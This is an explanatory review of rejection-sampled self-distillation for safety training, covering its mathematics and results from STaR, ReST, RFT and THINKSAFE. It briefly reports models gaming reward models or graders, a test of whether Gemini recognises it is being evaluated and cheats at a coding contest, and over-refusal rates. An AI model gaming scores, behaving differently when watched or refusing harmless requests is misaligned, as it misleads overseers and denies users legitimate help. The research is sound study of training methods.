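# Limits of Rejection-Sampled Self-Distillation as a Safety Training Method

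## How the method works and where it is used

Rejection-sampled self-distillation trains a language model on its own outputs. A developer samples several responses from the model, a judge throws out the unacceptable ones, and the developer fine-tunes the same model on the rest. Researchers first used it to improve models at mathematics and commonsense reasoning. Companies and academic groups now also use it for safety, for example to make a chat model refuse requests for help with fraud or hacking.

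Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces rejection sampling to computational statistics, where statisticians sample from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and discarding the draws that fail a test. Distillation ordinarily means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself or a frozen copy of it. Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no standard implementation and no settled explanation of why it works so well.

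### Sampling, judging and fine-tuning

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

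Here x is the prompt and y is a response of T tokens. The model's response distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses. So a model may refuse a harmful request nine times in ten and comply with the same request the tenth time.

Sampling means drawing a response at random from this distribution, token by token. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) define it as a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, so a high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Temperature matters because a judge can only pick from the responses that were sampled. In *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on its open-weight chat models, Meta reports that temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for one of the models when drawing 10 to 100 responses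 per prompt.

The judge is whatever decides which responses to keep. For a mathematics problem, it can be an answer key. For safety, it is more often a classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to score each response. The acceptance rate, written *a*, is the share of a model's responses to a prompt that the judge accepts.

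Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model's weights to give a fixed set of example responses higher probability. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each token in each example. The calculation is the same whether a person, another model or the model itself wrote the examples.

### One prompt through the loop

One prompt in the *Llama 2* paper is a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model writes the email 75% of the time and refuses otherwise.

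1. The developer draws eight responses. On average six of them are scam emails and two are refusals.
2. A safety classifier reads each response together with the prompt. If it makes no mistakes it keeps the refusals and discards the emails, so *a* is 0.25.
3. The developer pairs each refusal with the original prompt and adds the pairs to a training set. The set also holds accepted responses to many other prompts, including helpful answers to harmless ones, because a model that trains only on refusals may start refusing everything.
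4. SFT on this set makes the refusals more probable. The probabilities must sum to one, so other responses lose probability, although the discarded emails never enter the training.
5. The developer can sample again from the new model and repeat the process.

For a prompt with acceptance rate *a*, the chance that N draws produce nothing acceptable is (1 − *a*)^N. With eight draws, that chance is about 10 per cent at an acceptance rate of 0.25 and 92 per cent at 0.01. The prompts on which the model behaves worst are therefore the most likely to drop out of the training set. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing more responses or adding a steering prompt, an instruction such as "refuse harmful requests" that they include while sampling and remove before training.

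Many developers rank responses instead of passing or failing each one. In best-of-N selection, they draw N responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically drew between 10 and 30 responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. This method produces an example for every prompt, even when all the responses are bad. Developers can instead keep the highest-scoring responses across the whole collection. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the five highest scores include two responses to one prompt and none to another, whose best response scored only 0.6. Lambert also proposes a simple control in which a second copy of the model is fine-tuned on randomly chosen responses. If the model trained on the judge's picks does no better than this copy, the judge or the samples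 are providing no useful signal.

### Why developers use it

The main alternative is online reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly generates responses, receives scores and has its weights updated. The best-known algorithm of this kind, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs fresh samples from the model after each update, which takes a lot of compute for large models. In rejection sampling, the developer generates all the data from a fixed model before training starts.

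*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) gives several practical reasons for preferring this arrangement. One batch of samples can serve several rounds of fine-tuning, the procedure is stable, and it has few settings to tune. A developer can also read the selected data before training on it, and may notice that the model has found a way to get high scores for poor responses. The method also saves a lot of human labour, since nobody has to write the example responses.

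In safety training, self-generated data is also an inexpensive way to avoid the damage that an outside teacher can do to a model's reasoning. A developer could take safe examples from a stronger model, but the trained model would also pick up the stronger model's habits of reasoning and phrasing. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *THINKSAFE* on Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 44.95 per cent on four reasoning benchmarks before safety training. Its average fell to 43.97 after training on its own filtered responses and to 39.86 after training with SafeChain, a method that uses a larger teacher. However, STAR-1, which also relies on a larger teacher, slightly raised the reasoning score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

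In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues found that the method made the 0.6-billion-parameter model safer than GRPO did, in about one-seventh of the time, including the time to generate the data. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares responses within a sampled group.

### The main variants

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write reasoning and an answer for each problem, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned on it, and repeated the process. For problems the model got wrong, they supplied the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint before training. Later safety work uses steering prompts in the same way.

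Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) usually runs the loop once and draws far more responses. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem. They discarded the wrong ones and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations to limit near-copies in the training set.

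Gulcehre and colleagues developed ReST, in which each "Grow" step samples a large dataset from the model and several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the samples that score above a threshold. The threshold rises with each Improve step. They applied ReST to machine translation and kept the original human translations in the training mixture to stop the model from drifting. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM, which uses a pass-or-fail judge and no human-written outputs.

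These methods differ in which model they fine-tune each round. STaR and ReST-EM sample from the newest model but fine-tune the original one, to limit overfitting. ReST continues fine-tuning the newest model.

A deployed system can use best-of-N selection without any training by generating N responses to each user's question and showing only the best, but this takes roughly N times the compute. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses best-of-N distillation to avoid this, training a model so that a single response resembles the best of N. Part of the training objective is ordinary SFT on the winning responses. The other part works like reinforcement learning, so BOND is closely related to rejection-sampled self-distillation but is not a pure case of it.

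### Uses in safety training

*Llama 2* documents an early large-scale use of the method. Meta's annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and compared the model's responses, and the developers trained a safety reward model on those comparisons. They then sampled responses and fine-tuned on the ones with the highest reward. This was the only way they trained the first four versions of the chat model on human preferences; they added PPO afterwards. Given a prompt for a scam email, an early version wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery, while the final version refused and explained why. Because the final version was also trained with PPO, this comparison doesn't show what rejection sampling achieved alone. Meta sampled only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on that model's responses, so only the largest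 model learned from its own outputs.

A second procedure in *Llama 2* is closer to current practice. The developers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, sampled an answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. They found that this could make good answers worse, because the model focused too much on the instruction and raised vague, generic concerns. So they kept an answer sampled with the added sentence only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

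Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, revises bad responses instead of discarding them, as the loop does. In its supervised stage, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer according to a written principle and then rewrites it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. It then criticised this answer for invading the neighbour's privacy, and its rewrite advised against the hacking. The developers fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. Revision can produce a training example even when every first draft is harmful and a filter would reject them all. Bai and colleagues used this stage mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so that it would already produce acceptable answers to reward.

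Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced, uses a much longer steering prompt. In the first stage, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a reasoning model receives safety policies along with the prompt and writes out its reasoning and a response. The developer then removes the policies and fine-tunes on the prompt, reasoning and response, which trains the model to recall and apply rules it is no longer given. Reinforcement learning often follows. In the 2026 experiments, a stronger model writes the examples for a weaker one, so that version is distillation from a teacher.

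THINKSAFE applies the full loop to reasoning models that have become less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on mathematics and code. When sampling responses to harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They sample responses to harmless prompts without this instruction. They filter both sets with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and train the original model on the responses that pass. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 68 per cent to a still high 40 per cent. Over-refusal, meaning refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, rose only from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent.

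### How much fine-tuning contributes to safety

In most of these systems SFT is one of several training stages, and later reinforcement learning might account for most of a model's safety behavior. In 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this on the company's own models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained (trained to predict text), fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual SFT data, and compared them with the production models.

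Some tests posed ethical dilemmas, and an automatic rater recorded whether the model chose wrongly and whether it recognised that it was in a test. Others measured unsafe answers and over-refusal. A coding task gave the model a chance to cheat at a speed contest, and another set of tests used 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It warned against extending this conclusion to other model families and said that future versions of Gemini may differ.

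Readers raised useful objections to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*. One asked how the models scored after pretraining alone, because without that figure nobody can tell how much pretraining and SFT each contributed. Another suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case a different company's could matter more. The result does mean that the choice of fine-tuning examples matters, at least for Gemini, but it concerns the whole SFT mixture and so doesn't show that self-generated examples are especially good. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list the study among their safety team's efforts to change how Google trains its production models.

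Choosing those examples well is hard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, that removing examples of an unwanted trait from SFT data often fails to remove the trait from the model.

### Three worries about the method

Because every training example comes from the model, the method may only amplify what the model already does. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this limit in mathematics. Without hints, their model stopped improving once it could solve no new problems, because failed attempts provide nothing to train on. Similarly, if a model never refuses a certain kind of request, the method has no refusals to train it on. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model already gives to the responses a developer wants.

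Selection may also narrow the model's range of responses. The largest model that Yuan and colleagues sampled produced almost 89 correct solutions per 100 attempts, but on average fewer than three of them were distinct. In safety training, the equivalent would be a stock refusal to every sensitive question, including those that should get a careful answer.

When the judge wrongly accepts a response, that response enters the training set as an example to imitate. Such errors need not be rare. At the threshold Meta chose for its PPO stage, the Llama 2 safety reward model flagged 55 per cent of the unsafe responses in a test set, and about one in nine of the responses it flagged was safe.

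## What one round does to the model's probabilities

When a developer discards the responses that a judge rejects, the remaining responses follow a new distribution, which fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce. For a single prompt, this distribution has a simple formula. The formula describes what one round would achieve with unlimited samples and perfect training, and shows how much the model's probabilities would have to change.

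### The filtered distribution

Suppose the judge gives each response to a prompt x a plain yes or no. The acceptance rate *a* is then the sum of p(y | x) over all acceptable responses. Among the draws that pass, a response y therefore appears with probability

p⁺(y | x) = p(y | x) / *a* if the judge accepts y, and 0 if the judge rejects it.

One round of SFT trains the model towards the distribution its examples came from, because the SFT loss is lowest, on average, when the model's distribution matches that one.

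Suppose a model responds to a certain harmful request with curt refusals 15 per cent of the time, careful refusals that explain the danger and suggest a legal alternative 5 per cent of the time, and compliance 80 per cent of the time. If the judge accepts every refusal and nothing else, *a* is 0.2 and each refusal becomes five times as likely. The target is 75 per cent curt refusals, 25 per cent careful refusals and no compliance.

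The filter multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 1/*a*, so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Language models almost never assign a response exactly zero probability, but a very unlikely response stays very unlikely. A refusal with a probability of one in a billion rises only to one in 200 million. The ratios among accepted responses don't change, so curt refusals remain three times as common as careful ones. A developer who wants mostly careful refusals needs a judge that rejects the curt ones.

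The usual measure of how far the target lies from the original model is the KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all responses and equals the average of ln(q/p) over responses drawn from q. For the filtered distribution, q/p is 1/*a* for each of these responses, so the divergence is −ln *a*. In the refusal example, it is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

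| Acceptance rate *a* | Increase in each accepted response | KL divergence, −ln *a* | Chance that eight draws contain nothing acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 times | 0.11 nats | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 1.61 nats | 17% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 6.91 nats | 99% |

So the prompts most likely to drop out of the training set are also the ones that call for the largest change.

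The THINKSAFE paper by Lee and colleagues also measures the change by the share of probability that must move from some responses to others. For the filtered distribution, this share is 1 − *a*. If a safety classifier accepts 98 per cent of a model's answers to a harmless question, filtering can change the target's rate of correct answers by at most two percentage points. This is a good reason to expect self-generated answers to harmless prompts to preserve a model's abilities.

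### The closest accepted distribution

Many other distributions also contain only acceptable responses. A developer could train the model to repeat one stock refusal, or to copy the refusals of a stronger model. Lee and colleagues prove that the filtered distribution is the closest of them all to the original model. For any distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln *a* + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

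The proof uses the fact that p equals *a* times p⁺ on accepted responses. Substituting this into the definition of KL(r ‖ p) gives −ln *a* plus KL(r ‖ p⁺). The first term doesn't depend on r. The second is never negative and is zero only when r and p⁺ are identical, so KL(r ‖ p) is smallest only when r is p⁺.

In the refusal example, if each kind of refusal is treated as a single response, the filtered distribution is 1.61 nats from the original model. A model that always gives the curt refusal is 1.90 nats away, and one that always gives the careful refusal is 3.00 nats away, although most people would prefer the careful refusal. The lemma is only about closeness to the original, and it holds even when the judge accepts the wrong responses.

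Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, had already proved the same result and gave a reason to care about closeness. They fine-tuned models on a new task and measured how much worse the models became at unrelated ones. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in this forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in language models.

However, their best predictor of forgetting was KL(p ‖ q), the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the original model's responses. For the filtered distribution, this is infinite whenever the judge rejects a response that the original model can produce. Measured values stay finite because fine-tuned models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. Still, the lemma doesn't show that filtering minimises the quantity that best predicted forgetting. The direction it does cover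 was almost as good a predictor in the image classifier, at 93 per cent.

A steering prompt makes refusals easier to collect but changes the target distribution. Suppose an instruction to refuse raises curt refusals to 80 per cent of the samples and careful ones to 10 per cent. The judge then accepts 90 per cent of the samples, but the accepted mix is 89 per cent curt and 11 per cent careful, compared with 75 and 25 without the instruction. The developer removes the instruction before training, so the model still has to move from its unsteered distribution to this mix. By the lemma, that distance is the 1.61 nats required without steering, plus a penalty of 0.06 nats for the altered mix.

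Lee and colleagues show that the penalty is zero only when the instruction multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. They also derive a condition under which the steered target is closer to the original model than a teacher's responses are. This condition depends on how unevenly the instruction scales response probabilities, and a high acceptance rate alone doesn't satisfy it. They caution that a smaller divergence doesn't by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

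### Graded scores and best-of-N

A yes-or-no judge treats all accepted responses alike, so filtering with it preserves the ratios between their probabilities. A reward model can rank responses, and best-of-N selection uses this ranking, so it changes those ratios.

The exact distribution appears in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Assume that no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a random response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then the best of N draws is y with probability

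p_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the chance that all N draws score no higher than y. The second subtracts the chance that they all score lower than y, in which case y was not drawn.

Suppose a reward model ranks careful refusals above curt ones and curt refusals above compliance. With eight draws, the top-ranked response is a careful refusal 34 per cent of the time, a curt refusal 50 per cent and compliance 17 per cent. Careful refusals were a third as common as curt ones before selection and are about two-thirds as common after it. Some compliance remains because sometimes all eight draws comply and the developer still trains on one of them.

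The divergence of best-of-N from the original model is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the gap can be large. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as the developer takes more draws. The formula is close to exact when each response is so unlikely that the draws rarely repeat. In the refusal example with eight draws, the true divergence is 0.97 nats and the bound is 1.20.

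For the 10 to 30 draws that Meta typically used for Llama 3, the bound is between 1.40 and 2.43 nats, whatever the prompt. A yes-or-no filter has no such bound. At an acceptance rate of 0.001, the filter's target is 6.91 nats from the model's distribution, while the best-of-30 target is at most 2.43 nats away because the winner is usually the least bad of 30 unacceptable responses. Best-of-N also never reduces a response's probability to zero, so the divergence in the opposite direction stays finite. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it at N − 1 − ln N, or 4.92 nats for eight draws.

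A threshold like the one in ReST turns graded scores back into a yes-or-no filter. Raising it lowers *a*, so it raises −ln *a*.

Reinforcement learning often uses scores differently, rewarding high scores and penalising divergence from the original model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) compares this approach with SFT on best-of-N responses. Ideally, reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The size of a score difference therefore affects the result, whereas SFT on the highest-scoring response ignores how far it outscored the others. If all scores are 0 or 1, the result approaches the filtered distribution p⁺ as β shrinks towards zero.

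### The method as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues derived ReST-EM from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. They treat the judge's approval as observed and the response as hidden, so the aim is to maximise ln *a*, the log probability that the judge approves.

Computing *a* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every acceptable response, which isn't feasible. The procedure instead uses a lower bound. For a yes-or-no judge and any distribution q over accepted responses,

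ln *a* ≥ −KL(q ‖ p)

The expectation step holds the model fixed and picks the q that maximises this bound. By the lemma, this q is the filtered distribution, and the bound then equals ln *a*. In practice, this step is sampling and filtering. The maximisation step holds q fixed and changes the model's weights to reduce KL(q ‖ p), as SFT on the accepted responses does.

If a developer could carry out both steps exactly, the average of ln *a* over the training prompts would never fall from one round to the next. The acceptance rate on some prompts could still fall while the average rises, and the guarantee doesn't extend to prompts outside the training set. It also concerns what the judge accepts, so the judge's mistakes can carry over into later rounds.

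Shenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger result. Under certain conditions, repeating the two steps leads to the accepted distribution closest to the original model, among those the model can represent. They note that neural networks don't generally satisfy one of these conditions, which restricts the shape of the set of representable distributions.

### The method as policy-gradient learning

The same calculation can also be described as reinforcement learning. A gradient is the direction in which to change a model's weights to raise some quantity fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response and multiplies the gradient of ln p(y | x) by the reward. If the reward is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, the rejected responses contribute nothing and each accepted response contributes the same gradient as in SFT. Zelikman and colleagues used this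 argument to describe STaR as an approximation to policy-gradient learning.

The match is exact only for the first update. After that, online reinforcement learning would sample again from the changed model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the version with fresh samples on chemistry questions, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. This version behaved much like GRPO and changed the model less than SFT on another model's correct answers did. Because they kept resampling, the experiment doesn't show that one round on a fixed dataset would keep the model equally close to the original.

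The way a developer averages the accepted gradients affects how much weight each prompt gets. Suppose the developer draws N responses and the judge accepts K of them. Adding up the accepted gradients and dividing by N estimates the gradient of *a*. Dividing by K instead gives something close to the gradient of ln *a*, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* The gradient of ln *a* is the gradient of *a* divided by *a*, so it puts more weight on prompts with low acceptance rates.

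A developer makes this choice whenever they build a training set. Pooling every accepted response corresponds to dividing by N. With eight draws per prompt, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9 then contributes about seven examples on average, and one with a rate of 0.2 contributes fewer than two. Keeping the same number of examples for every prompt with at least one accepted response corresponds to dividing by K.

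Limited sampling weakens the extra emphasis on hard prompts. From the formulas in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average weight on a prompt after dividing by K works out as

(1 − (1 − *a*)^N) / *a*

With unlimited draws, the weight is 1/*a*, where *a* is the prompt's acceptance rate. For a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.001, that is 1,000. With eight draws, the weight for the same prompt is just under 8, because the prompt usually yields no examples. For a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.2, the weight is 4.2 with eight draws and 5 with unlimited draws.

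Researchers disagree about whether ln *a* is a better objective than *a*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats ln *a* as the principled choice when responses are either right or wrong, and reports that an algorithm built to approximate it outperformed GRPO on every task tested. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer it, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach an acceptance rate of 1 with either objective. The choice could matter in safety training, because training usually stops well before the acceptance rate reaches 1 and the model behaves worst on the prompts with the lowest acceptance rates.

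### What happens to rejected responses

Rejected responses lose probability only because the accepted ones gain it. Some other methods learn from rejected responses directly. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025), training that pushes down old, rejected samples can keep lowering their probability without limit and damage the model. In the paper's account, SFT on accepted responses avoids this problem and is stable, but it keeps the model closer to the distribution that produced the samples, so the developer has to resample sooner to make further progress.

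A small calculation shows how indirectly SFT affects rejected responses. The example model stores one adjustable score for each possible response and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Its responses are those of the refusal example plus a rare and especially dangerous one with a probability of 0.1 per cent, which lowers ordinary compliance to 79.9 per cent. Each step of SFT changes a response's score in proportion to p⁺ − p, its target probability minus its current one. After one large step (step size 1), the probabilities are as follows.

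| Response | Before | After one step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compliance | 79.9% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Rare dangerous response | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0% |
| Curt refusal | 15% | 39.3% | 75% |
| Careful refusal | 5% | 8.8% | 25% |

The rare response becomes more likely even though the judge would reject it. Training lowers its score in proportion to its probability, which is tiny, so the score hardly changes, and the response gains some of the probability that ordinary compliance loses. With enough further training it would disappear, but a developer who stops early could leave it more likely than before. Real models share weights across responses, so they may behave differently.

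### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume unlimited samples. In eight draws, a response with a probability of 5 per cent fails to appear 66 per cent of the time, so most training sets would contain no careful refusal to this prompt, although careful refusals make up a quarter of the target. Raising the sampling temperature also changes the filtered distribution, because it changes the response probabilities before the judge filters the responses. STaR takes only the model's most likely token at each step, so it produces at most one response per problem and doesn't show what else the model might produce.

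They also assume that training reaches its target. In the one-step example, curt refusals are three times as common as careful ones both before training and in the target, but 4.5 times as common after the step. Partial training can therefore favour the more common of two acceptable responses even though the judge treats them equally.

Lee and colleagues calculate how much an imperfect fit can lower the acceptance rate. If δ is the KL divergence of the target from the trained model, the trained model's acceptance rate is at least e^−δ. The judge will therefore accept at least 61 per cent of the model's responses if training reduces δ to 0.5, and at least 90 per cent if it reduces δ to 0.1. This bound guarantees an improvement only if training brings δ below its initial value, −ln *a*.

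For harmless prompts, they show that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1 − *a* + √(δ/2), where *a* is the acceptance rate and δ measures the imperfect fit. With an acceptance rate of 0.98 and a δ of 0.02, the average can change by up to 0.12, of which 0.10 comes from the imperfect fit. Fine-tuning could therefore change a model's answers to harmless questions even if the filter hardly alters them.

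The formulas treat each prompt separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. It became worse at recognising clothing. They could predict the size of such losses but not explain what caused them. Safety training relies on the same effect to make models refuse harmful requests that were not in the training set. Models can also start refusing harmless requests this way, and the lemma doesn't limit how many.

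## What STaR, ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning changed in reasoning

In theory, one round of rejection-sampled self-distillation makes a model more likely to give acceptable responses that it could already give. Four sets of experiments from 2022 and 2023 measured how much this helps in practice on commonsense questions, mathematics, programming and translation. All but the translation experiments checked responses with an answer key or automatic tests, which rarely accepted a wrong final answer.

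### STaR and the use of hints

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards. They showed the model a few worked examples and then asked it to reason through thousands of problems. They graded each final answer against the answer key and ignored the reasoning. They repeated this process until accuracy stopped rising.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J answered 36.6 per cent correctly before training when prompted to write out its reasoning. STaR raised this to 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them. GPT-3, a model about 30 times as large, scored 73.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. But the same fine-tuning raised GPT-J's score without written reasoning from 20.9 to 60.0 per cent. Much of STaR's gain may therefore come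 from practice with this kind of question.

The hints helped here because GPT-J could usually write a plausible argument for an answer it had been shown. They raised the share of training questions that yielded a usable example from 70 to 87 per cent. They did very little on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that take two to eight steps, where knowing the answer doesn't help much if the model can't write the steps that lead to it. Accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent after 36 rounds without hints, and ten more rounds with hints brought it only to 10.7 per cent. Hints supplied examples for 0.5 per cent of the training problems.

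GPT-J also learned to add numbers of up to five digits, writing out each carry. Before training, it solved fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums. Without hints, it did badly on sums of a given length until it could do slightly shorter ones well. With hints, it learned several lengths at once and solved 32 per cent of two-digit sums after a single round. After 16 rounds, STaR's overall accuracy was 89.5 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on. So the loop can progress from easy problems to harder ones, provided the model can solve some of the easy ones at the start.

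The judge checked only the answer, so it also let through bad reasoning. On a five-way question, a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time, and simple word association gets about 30 per cent. One CommonsenseQA question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog would be barking. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, that the answer was "tree". In another case, after training on some examples that included hints, the model explained why a man might wait for his wife at an airport, then answered "train station" because the hint gave that answer.

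The reasoning still improved on average. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and the raters were 30 per cent more likely to rank the later explanation higher. The raters also preferred the model's explanations to human-written ones, but the human-written ones were a weak baseline. In a later version of the dataset they came from, one sentence about rivers and valleys appears more than 400 times.

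A developer who wants examples for harder problems can also draw more samples at a higher temperature. In the STaR experiments, this made the models worse because more of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning. On addition problems, the written working eventually became nonsense. In early tests with a stronger model, Singh and colleagues instead found that hints greatly increased the number of solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning, so they used temperature sampling. Neither technique is clearly safer when the grader checks only the final answer. Steering prompts work similarly to hints, so they also call for caution.

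### Distinct solutions in rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues tested RFT on GSM8K with LLaMA and LLaMA 2, two families of open models from Meta. They fine-tuned each model on the 7,473 human-written training solutions, then used it to generate 100 new solutions to each problem. After removing wrong solutions and near-copies, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model once on the human solutions and the remaining new ones.

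| Model | Accuracy with human solutions only | Accuracy after adding its own solutions | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 2.78 |

The largest model solved the training problems most often but gained nothing from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the model having memorised the human solutions during the first fine-tuning, so that it mostly reproduced them. Other results support this. Keeping near-copies of solutions made the training set much larger but gave about the same accuracy. Drawing more solutions helped, but less with each doubling, because new ones became harder to find. For LLaMA 7B, doubling the draws from 50 to 100 raised the number of distinct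 solutions per problem only from 3.94 to 5.25.

Pooling the solutions from all four 7B and 13B models gave almost 13 distinct solutions per problem. LLaMA 7B reached 49.3 per cent with this pool, up from 41.7 per cent with only its own solutions. The 33B model also improved, to 57.9 per cent, with a pool that included its own solutions. Its improvement came mainly from the smaller models' solutions, since adding its own barely changed the results. Each model learned mostly from the others, so this was no longer self-distillation, but the results show that the 33B model could still benefit from correct solutions that differed from the ones it already produced.

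Yuan and colleagues also conclude that weaker models gain more from RFT. Their results for models trained only on their own samples give little support for this. The four smaller models gained between 4.8 and 6.1 points, in no clear order, and the 33B model's failure to improve could be due to its repetitive samples. The pattern is much clearer with the pooled solutions, where LLaMA 7B gained 13.4 points, LLaMA 2 13B gained 5.4, and a 65B model gained nothing.

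### Several rounds compared with one

RFT runs the loop once. Gulcehre and colleagues used ReST to test whether repeating it helps in machine translation. Translation has no single right answer, so they scored each translation with a reward model. On a German-to-English test, the average score was 70.9 out of 100 after training on human translations. One Grow step followed by four Improve steps, each with a higher threshold, raised it to 77.8. Sampling again from the improved model and running three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO, with about as much data as one Grow step, reached only 71.6.

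Human raters preferred the translations from every version of ReST to those from the original model. But their ratings were highest after one Grow step, even though the reward model's scores kept rising with further steps. The researchers suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the translations became less like those it was trained on.

Singh and colleagues avoided that problem by checking results directly. They applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set and 2,342 programming problems from the introductory part of APPS. They checked the mathematics solutions against an answer key and ran the programs on test cases. In each round they drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. They trained on at most ten correct solutions to each, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate.

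The reported gains from ReST-EM on MATH were 5.94 percentage points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest, PaLM 2-L. On APPS they were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The larger model gained slightly more on both benchmarks, whereas with RFT larger models gained less. MATH and APPS are harder than GSM8K, and ReST-EM samples from a model that hasn't first been trained on human solutions to the same problems, so the larger model could have memorised less.

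PaLM 2-L scored 41.0 per cent on MATH after two rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. To test whether repetition mattered or only the amount of data, the researchers also ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, and the model scored 40.3 per cent. Sampling from an improved model therefore seems to help, but the difference is small and comes from single training runs. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to random variation between runs.

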